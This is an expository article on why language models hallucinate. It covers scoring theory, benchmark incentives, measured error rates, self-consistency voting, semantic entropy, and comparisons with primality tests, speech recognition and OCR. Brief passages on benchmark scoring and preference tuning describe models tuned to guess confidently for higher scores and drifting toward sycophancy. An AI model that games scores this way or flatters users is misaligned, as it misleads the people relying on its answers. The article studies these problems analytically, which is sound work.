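Kalai and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The test for the simpler task consists half of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half of random errors. Any language model can take it by accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If |*V*| is the number of valid statements, then

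$$\text{error rate in writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate in judging}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The proof starts with the test, which is half valid text and half errors. Twice the error rate in judging therefore equals the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of possible errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the share of possible errors above it is at most the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of valid text below the threshold is within δ of the share of the model's own output below it. That output consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements add up to at most |*V*|/|*E*| because each has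 a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Adding the two bounds gives the formula.

If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the statements on some subject, and false statements greatly outnumber true ones, at least about 20% of what it writes on that subject is wrong. Ordinary pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small. If the model assigned too much or too little probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements.

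Treating hallucination as a classification error makes it less mysterious, because statisticians have long known why classifiers err. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with people's birthdays, and sometimes the model can't represent the pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. With greedy decoding, it gives both sentences the same ending, so one of them is wrong on every run.

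Modern models have milder versions of this problem. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. It processes the word as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Greedy decoding makes a model's output badly calibrated, so the bound no longer applies. This can help by making the model abstain instead of guessing, but only if "I don't know" is already more likely than any single guess. For example, if a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates, greedy decoding always returns "I don't know", while sampling names a date nine times in ten.

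### Why guessing outscores "I don't know"

Developers could tune models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess has an expected score of

$$p-k(1-p)$$

Abstaining always scores 0. Without a penalty, the expected score of a guess is *p*, so even a wild guess beats abstaining. With a penalty, guessing is better only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the test instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which makes guessing worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score of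 a guess.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can raise a model's score substantially. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that abstains on those 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 70 on average and ranks higher, despite giving an average of 30 wrong answers. Deducting 1 point per wrong answer would lower the guessing model's average score to 40, and deducting 3 points would lower it to −20.

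Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers also encourages developers to tune models to give the same answer every time, even when that answer is probably wrong. When a model's probabilities match its chances of being right, it usually scores higher by always giving its most likely answer than by sampling from those probabilities.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers doubt that adding a few special hallucination tests would help while the main rankings reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

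The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much of today's hallucination it explains. The paper argues from incentives and reports no experiment comparing models trained under the two scoring rules.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They treat a model as a computable function that returns one output for each input, so their theorem is about models with no randomness. Another computable function, *f*, gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, its output differs from that of *f* on at least one input.

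The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. Put the models in a numbered list, counting each stage of training as a separate model. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all current ones.
2. Put all possible inputs in a second numbered list.
3. Define the correct answer to input 0 as something other than what model 0 returns, the correct answer to input 1 as something other than what model 1 returns, and so on.

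Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input. If the correct answer to input number n instead differs from the output of every model numbered n or lower, then every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

The "truth" in this proof is a function that Xu and colleagues construct to contradict the models. They argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But it doesn't follow that the facts people ask about, such as birthdays or drug doses, contradict any particular model in this way.

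Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could answer those questions, do well-formed sums, and return "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would still hallucinate by Xu and colleagues' definition, which counts anything other than the one correct output as an error. The disagreement is largely about whether abstaining is an error. Kalai and colleagues' definition seems to better fit the needs of somebody who wants a true summary of a contract, because a gap in the summary is inconvenient but not false. Their program would, however, be useless for most of what people ask of a chat assistant.

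Another reply is that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, though they accept the theorem and even prove a slightly stronger one. Suppose a model fails on every request longer than a million characters. There are infinitely many such requests, but if only one request in a billion is that long, hardly anybody will notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long requests tend to be.

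Suzuki and colleagues' theorem is no more practical than the impossibility theorem it responds to. It assumes nothing about how answers relate to questions, so in the worst case the training data would have to cover nearly every request that people are likely to send. Real training data fall short on facts that appear in them only once or never. But Suzuki and colleagues do show that the impossibility theorem can't account for the errors people actually meet, which must come from the data or the algorithm.

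### What preference tuning can contribute

Preference tuning can reduce falsehoods that graders can recognize. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. For facts the model never learned, tuning can mainly teach it when to abstain.

Suppose the untuned model guesses 90% of the time on a group of questions, abstains 10% of the time, and gets a third of its guesses right. Graders check every answer and award 1 for a right one, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", so a guess scores −1/3 on average. If tuning can change only how often the model guesses, the formula for the best possible model applies with "guess" and "abstain" as the two options. At β = 0.1, the odds of abstaining rise by a factor of *e*<sup>3.33</sup>, or 28, and the tuned model abstains 76% of the time. A higher penalty for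 errors or a smaller β would bring that close to 100%.

Now suppose the algorithm and penalty weight stay the same, but the graders can't check the facts and prefer a confident answer, so any guess earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The odds of guessing rise by a factor of *e*<sup>10</sup>, about 22,000. Abstentions fall to about five in a million, and two thirds of the guesses are still wrong. Rewards like these may well contribute to the calibration loss and sycophancy that researchers have found in tuned models.

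Graders can check a birthday in seconds, but an expert needs hours to check a ten-page legal analysis. Preference tuning therefore helps least with long, specialized documents, where an undetected error does the most harm. Teaching the model the missing facts is also risky. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

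### Measured rates in late 2025 and 2026

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model abstains or makes something up when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that the model-testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, counts the two separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 0. At launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had more right answers than wrong ones.

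The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions, which makes it easy to misread. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, reports 39% accuracy for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. So out of 100 questions, each model got 39 right, but Grok 4 got 39 wrong and GPT-5 got 49 wrong.

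In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, so scores on the new version, v1.1, are not comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on v1.1, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that out of 100 questions Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong.

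Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by nine points. The two tie at a penalty of about half a point, and at a penalty of 3 points Gemini 4 Carbon leads by about 45 to 2. Someone who can check each answer quickly may prefer the model that knows more, but someone who can't should prefer the one that abstains.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%, but it isn't in the top three on net score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. On a late table for the old version, Artificial Analysis listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small presumably knows almost none of the answers on this test and declines nearly every question it doesn't know.

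Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's cards use *100Q-Hard*, an internal set of difficult factual questions that models answer without web search. *Honesty & Hallucinations* (2026), a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in spring 2026 the model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27% wrong. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

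Errors are rarer on everyday requests. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's late-2025 card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that about 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The test used prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. The second figure is higher because a response usually contains several claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, a report with 100 claims would have a 55% chance of containing at least one false claim.

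## What agreement between repeated answers says about truth

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even a user who knew nothing about him could tell that at least two were wrong. If a question has only one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because a model can repeat a mistake, as several did with the seahorse emoji. But it can still be evidence, and several methods use random sampling to collect it.

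### Taking a vote

The simplest method is a majority vote, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The software asks the same question several times at a temperature above zero, so the model works its way to an answer afresh each time. It then ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the final answer of run *i* and there are *N* runs, the result is

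$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$$

The sum counts the runs that ended in the answer *y*, and the formula picks the *y* with the highest count. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, voting over forty runs raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school math problems in GSM8K. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the gain to errors that differed between runs. Voting would not raise the score if every run made the same errors.

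Voting can find the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each. In 41 runs, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the right answer nearly always wins. Now suppose that a single wrong answer has the whole 60%. Each run is as accurate as before, but voting makes the result worse:

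| Number of runs | 1 | 5 | 11 | 41 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the vote is right | 40% | 32% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

Voting over more runs steadily improves accuracy only on questions where the right answer is also the model's most likely answer, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists steady improvement as a property of the method. As the number of runs grows, the score on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

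On hard questions, that share can be low. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, which scored close to chance. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), a vote among five answers from very small models beat greedy decoding by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight cases and trailed it by 3 points in the other.

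Voting adds little to strong models' accuracy for a different reason: their answers hardly vary. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they missed a question they typically chose the same wrong option every time. For GPT-5, voting corrected 18 first answers and spoiled none. A small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters gained more, about 4 points, but voting spoiled 58 of its answers while correcting 98.

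The net figure doesn't show those 58. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) argues for counting corrected and spoiled answers separately when a later step, such as more reasoning or a second model, overrules the majority vote. Someone who has already acted on a right answer may care a good deal about how often that step replaces right answers with wrong ones.

Agreement may be more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Voting among three runs added at most 2 points of accuracy, because an early wrong action tended to lead every run to the same mistake. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the tasks.

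### Counting meanings instead of words

Voting needs answers that software can compare directly, such as numbers or letters. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, deal with this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. They used ten answers at temperature 1.
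2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgments.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the answers that fall in group *c*, and the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

If ten answers split 9 to 1, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. If they split 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 = 1.089. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common answers, which is easier to picture.

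| Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy | Equivalent number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 10 |

A fuller version weights the groups by the probabilities the model gave the texts, but it performed about the same. Neither version identifies which group is true, so in the 9 to 1 case the one differing answer could be right.

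The study tested six chat or instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, for 30 combinations. The questions ranged from trivia and biology to school arithmetic. The researchers gave the models no source passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, the researchers also took one answer at temperature 0.1 and tested whether the entropy predicted that answer's errors.

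The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for choosing which answers to check first, but it is far from guaranteeing that an answer is right.

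Grouping can also raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software counted these as different answers, although both were right.

Longer texts are harder to compare, because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different things. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions to which the claim would be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. This method beat the alternatives on most measures, though asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true did slightly better once the software had discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims. A contract summary could go through the same procedure, which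 would take several extra requests per claim.

### Errors that every run repeats

Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another seed might have produced a different one. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Farquhar made the same point in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM.

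Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy separately on errors that varied between samples and on errors that all 15 samples repeated, using four small models and two sets of questions. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about the same as guessing or worse.

A score can fall below 0.5 because the method treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is right. A repeated error has an entropy near zero, so it looks more trustworthy than right answers that vary a little.

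Asking a different model helps more than asking the same one again. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the internal state of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. Adding it to a classifier on the first model improved detection of repeated errors in every test. But two models that learned from the same mistaken web pages can still agree on a wrong answer, as GPT-5 and Claude did about the seahorse.

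### Ten attempts at the same exam

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked 26 models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each at three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, the small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently at low temperature.

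| Model | Temperature | Consistently answered | Right among those | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 71% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |

In the example of Australia's capital, all ten draws return Canberra about 93% of the time at temperature 0.2 but less than 2% of the time at temperature 1. Agreement at a high temperature is more informative because unanimity at a low temperature mostly reflects the setting.

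For the largest model in the table, agreement between repeated answers is almost no evidence that they are right. Its consistent answers are right 81% of the time, against 80.5% for all its answers, because it is consistent on nearly everything. At temperature 0.3 it got about 19% of the questions wrong, and 18% of all questions had answers that were wrong but consistent.

Agreement between repeated answers was an even weaker sign of correctness on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3 8B without instruction tuning got 49% of its consistent answers right, compared with an average accuracy of 47%. BioMistral-7B, a model tuned on medical text, answered 75% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3 but got only a third of those right.

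### Reasoning models

A model that reasons at length may consider and reject several answers within one run, so it isn't obvious that further runs add anything. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They compared agreement (the share of runs that gave the most common answer), the numerical confidence the model stated when asked, and the plain average of the two. The table gives the AUROC.

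| Subject | Agreement, 8 runs | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs | Both, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Science and engineering | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Humanities | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Agreement still carries information in these models, but combining it with stated confidence over two runs worked better than using either measure alone over eight. When Del and colleagues ran one model with long and with short reasoning, using the same total number of tokens for each, agreement was the weaker signal under long reasoning.

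The averages combine very different results. On 60 competition mathematics problems, agreement over eight runs scored 0.90 and beat stated confidence. On law questions, agreement scored only 0.67, stated confidence 0.59, and the two together 0.68. Legal work is a likely use for such checks, but even the combined check would rank nearly one pair in three wrongly. All of these tests had short, definite answers, so a written legal opinion would presumably be harder to check.

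### Whether tuning weakens the signal

Training that narrows a model's outputs could make repeating a question less informative, because wrong answers would stop varying too. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group on 1% of the questions for the untuned version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version. In those cases the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

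The size of the effect depends on the model and its training. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1% for Mistral 7B. Liu also followed two model families through their training stages. In one, the share of single-group questions rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 4% after DPO. In the other, the share ended at 0.5%. Liu attributes the effect to DPO, but in the first family the average number of groups fell about as much after supervised fine-tuning as it did after DPO.

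It also depends heavily on how the software groups the answers. Liu's main method groups two answers together if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, whatever they mean. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, that method found a single group for 40%, while a method based on numerical representations of meaning found one for 79%. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200 cut the share with a single group from 32% to 8%.

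A larger gap in the argument is that less variation need not mean worse detection. The untuned Qwen model's ten answers averaged 9.3 groups and an entropy of 2.16, out of a possible 2.30. A score near its maximum on almost every question is about as uninformative as one that is always zero. Semantic entropy did detect errors poorly in Liu's tuned model, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but the test used questions that tend to lead models into shared misconceptions, and there is no matching score for the untuned model. The much higher AUROC of 0.79 in the *Nature* study came entirely from tuned models.

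The trials by Pinhanez and colleagues allow a rough comparison of models before and after instruction tuning. At temperature 0.7 on MMLU-Redux, IBM's untuned Granite 3.1 8B was consistent on 41% of the questions it got right and 10% of those it got wrong. For the tuned version, the figures were 72% and 31%, so it repeated far more of both its right answers and its errors. As a yes-or-no test of correctness, consistency had an AUROC of 0.66 before tuning and 0.71 after. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.68 before and 0.72 after. At temperature 0.3, Granite's was 0.67 before and 0.64 after, so the comparison shows no clear loss in how well consistency separates right answers from wrong ones.

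Neither experiment isolates preference tuning and scores the same detector before and after it, so these results don't establish that preference tuning weakens the signal, though the worry is reasonable. The copies of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues used, one from each training stage, would be good models for testing this.

When repeated answers all fall into one group, the token probabilities within a single run may still help detect errors. On these questions, Liu found that average uncertainty per token detected errors with an AUROC of 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The AUROC reached up to 0.72 on GSM8K, where keeping only the more certain half of the answers raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Answer length predicted errors even better there (AUROC 0.85), probably because hard problems need longer answers.

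Deterministic serving is much less of a problem. Ten greedy runs on a deterministic engine produce ten copies of one text, so comparing them is pointless. But SGLang's deterministic mode can draw ten answers with ten different seeds, and anyone with the same set-up can later repeat the check and get the same entropy. It is wise to fix the seeds in advance, because someone who chooses them afterwards can keep trying until ten answers agree. Customers of a hosted model that accepts no seed can still ask ten times, but they can't reproduce the result.

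## How the errors of deterministic tools differ from those of generative models

Deterministic tools, such as parsers, calculators and rule-based extractors, always return the same output for the same input, so running them again can't expose their errors. People rely on these tools anyway, largely because they can learn how a tool goes wrong and then look for that kind of mistake.

A bounded error is one whose possible forms, places or probability somebody can state in advance, and so design a check for it. An open-ended error can take any plausible form anywhere in the output, and nobody knows a list of checks that covers it. It is tempting to equate bounded errors with deterministic tools, but an error can be predictable in at least four separate ways:

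- it recurs whenever the same input does;
- it belongs to a known type;
- it appears in a predictable place;
- it has a stated probability.

Determinism guarantees only that a tool will repeat an error when given the same input. This helps an engineer find the cause of an error somebody has already noticed, but it doesn't help a reviewer work out where to look for the next one.

### A random test with a proven error bound

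Encryption software often finds the large prime numbers it needs with the Miller–Rabin test, which makes random choices. To test an odd number *n*, the program writes *n* − 1 as 2<sup>*s*</sup>*d*, where *d* is odd, and picks a random number *a*, called the base. It computes the remainder of *a*<sup>*d*</sup> after division by *n*, then squares the result up to *s* − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly composite, meaning not prime.

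For example, 91 is 7 × 13. Since 91 − 1 = 2 × 45, the program only has to compute the remainder of *a*<sup>45</sup> when divided by 91. With base 2 the remainder is 57, which shows that 91 is composite, but with base 10 it is 90, so 91 passes as a possible prime. Of the bases from 1 to 90, 18 give this wrong result.

Mathematicians have proved that no composite number passes for more than a quarter of the bases. If the program repeats the test with *k* independently chosen bases, a composite number passes every round with a probability of at most

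$$4^{-k}$$

After ten rounds, the Miller-Rabin primality test has less than a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking any given composite number for a prime. After twenty, the chance is less than one in a trillion. The test never rejects a prime, so this is the only kind of error it can make. Two runs on the same composite number can disagree because the test is random, but the chance of error is still bounded.

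(The bound applies to composite numbers that enter the test, not to numbers that pass it. If only one candidate in 700 is prime, up to 0.07% of the numbers that pass ten rounds could be composite.)

Making the test deterministic doesn't in itself make it more accurate. A program that always uses base 2 accepts 2,047, which is 23 × 89, as prime on every run. One that always uses the twelve primes from 2 to 37 is known to be right about every number below 2<sup>64</sup>, but only because mathematicians have established that no composite number in that range passes all twelve. Nobody has found a composite number that passes the Baillie–PSW test, another widely used method, or proved that none exists.

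Language models, by contrast, can be deterministic but have no known bound on their errors. With greedy decoding on a deterministic engine, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital will do so every time it is given the same prompt, and its next error could be anywhere and about anything. Repeated sampling doesn't give a bound like 4<sup>−*k*</sup> either. That bound holds because, for any composite number, at least three quarters of the bases expose it as composite, and there is no theorem that most of a model's runs will expose a false answer.

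### Speech recognition

Mistakes in automatic transcripts often sound like what the speaker said. A program might write "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", and most readers would guess the right word. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, released in 2022, also makes a different kind of mistake, in which it adds fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used Whisper in spring 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find invented text, the researchers ran each recording twice and looked for transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than a human transcript. In one recording, the speaker mentions only bread and peanut butter, but Whisper added softened butter in a mixing bowl in April and sticks dipped in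 egg wash in May.

Manual review confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or a false claim of authority. The transcripts varied even though the temperature was zero.

The search compared two runs of Whisper, so it would have missed any false sentence that Whisper added in both. Koenecke and colleagues therefore call their figure a likely undercount. If Whisper's output had been perfectly repeatable, their method would have found no errors.

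The researchers also sent the 187 recordings to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. The comparison was biased against Whisper, because they had chosen recordings on which it failed. A service that invented text in a random 1.4% of recordings would still have had about a 7% chance of inventing none in these 187. It is less likely that all five services avoided inventing text by luck, so the recordings themselves probably didn't cause Whisper's inventions. But the other services' overall rates of invention remain unknown.

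Speech recognizers from companies other than OpenAI now also invent text, a problem that Koenecke and colleagues considered specific to OpenAI in early 2024. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognizers on audio files of noise, for which the correct transcript is empty. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system.

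Whisper's tendency to invent text may also pass to models trained on its output. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts that Whisper produced. It is unclear how much of the tendency such models inherit. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), earlier research found Distil-Whisper less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

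### Reading scanned pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Conventional OCR programs match shapes to characters from a fixed alphabet. Vision-language models write the text token by token, as a chat assistant does, so their knowledge of the language can influence what they write.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared two conventional programs, Kraken and Tesseract, with five vision-language models on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The models used greedy decoding. The researchers then made artificial pages with scrambled letters. A tool that only reads should copy the nonsense, while one that relies on learned patterns of the language may turn it into something more plausible. The table gives the median share of wrong characters on real pages and the median rise, in percentage points, under the heaviest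 scrambling.

| Tool | Greek, real pages | Arabic, real pages | Greek, rise when scrambled | Arabic, rise when scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken (conventional) | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract (conventional) | 7.5% | 24.6% | 6.05 | 5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | 17.09 | 11.32 |
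| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 42.45 | 26.24 |

On real pages, neither kind of tool was consistently more accurate. Kraken, a conventional program trained on similar books, did best, but Tesseract, the other conventional program, was the worst of all on Arabic. Scrambling the letters raised every model's error rate more than either conventional program's. Karamolegkou and colleagues caution that the models might just handle unfamiliar letter sequences badly, without "repairing" them toward real words. Reordering whole words, with their letters left intact, changed hardly anything.

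Only the models produced endless repetition, stray formatting codes, or text in the wrong alphabet. Each of these failures was rare. Repetition, for example, affected 1.1% of one model's Greek pages. Kraken and Tesseract are much less able to fail in these ways because the task constrains their alphabet and output length.

Tools with equal character error rates can still make different kinds of mistakes, which matters to a proofreader. Kraken and LightOnOCR both got 4.1% of Greek characters wrong, but Kraken's mistakes affected 11.7% of the words and LightOnOCR's affected 17.8%. The generative models' wrong words were also more often real words, which a spelling checker would accept. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) finds a similar contrast between TrOCR, a neural network built for character recognition, and a general vision-language model. TrOCR stayed closer to the visible letters,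 though its errors could cascade along a damaged line, while the general model could silently modernize old spellings. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) warns that common benchmarks, which are mostly clean modern pages, may reward this kind of guessing.

Restricting the output of an already trained model can increase its errors. When Karamolegkou and colleagues allowed only Greek-compatible tokens, the median error rates of the two Qwen models rose by 62 and 75 percentage points. Having a language model correct the text without seeing the page improved the output of four of the seven tools on Greek but worsened the output of six of the seven on Arabic.

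### Reports from data and legal research

Programs have long written routine reports by filling in templates. A template might produce "Sales rose by 4% to $12 million" by choosing "rose" or "fell" and filling in two numbers. If the programmer forgot the case of no change, the report for every company with flat sales will contain "rose by 0%". Testing the template with a rise, a fall, a zero and a missing value would reveal the problem. If someone connected the sales slot to the profits column, every report could be wrong.

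A neural model given the same table might write the same sentence and add that a new product drove the growth. A program that compares the numbers in the text with those in the table would accept the sentence, even though the table doesn't mention a product. A reviewer therefore has to check every clause against the data.

Legal research poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. A traditional keyword search returns documents that contain the chosen terms. It can miss an important case or return one that a higher court has overruled, but it produces no statements about what a case decided. Newer AI research tools search a database, then pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.

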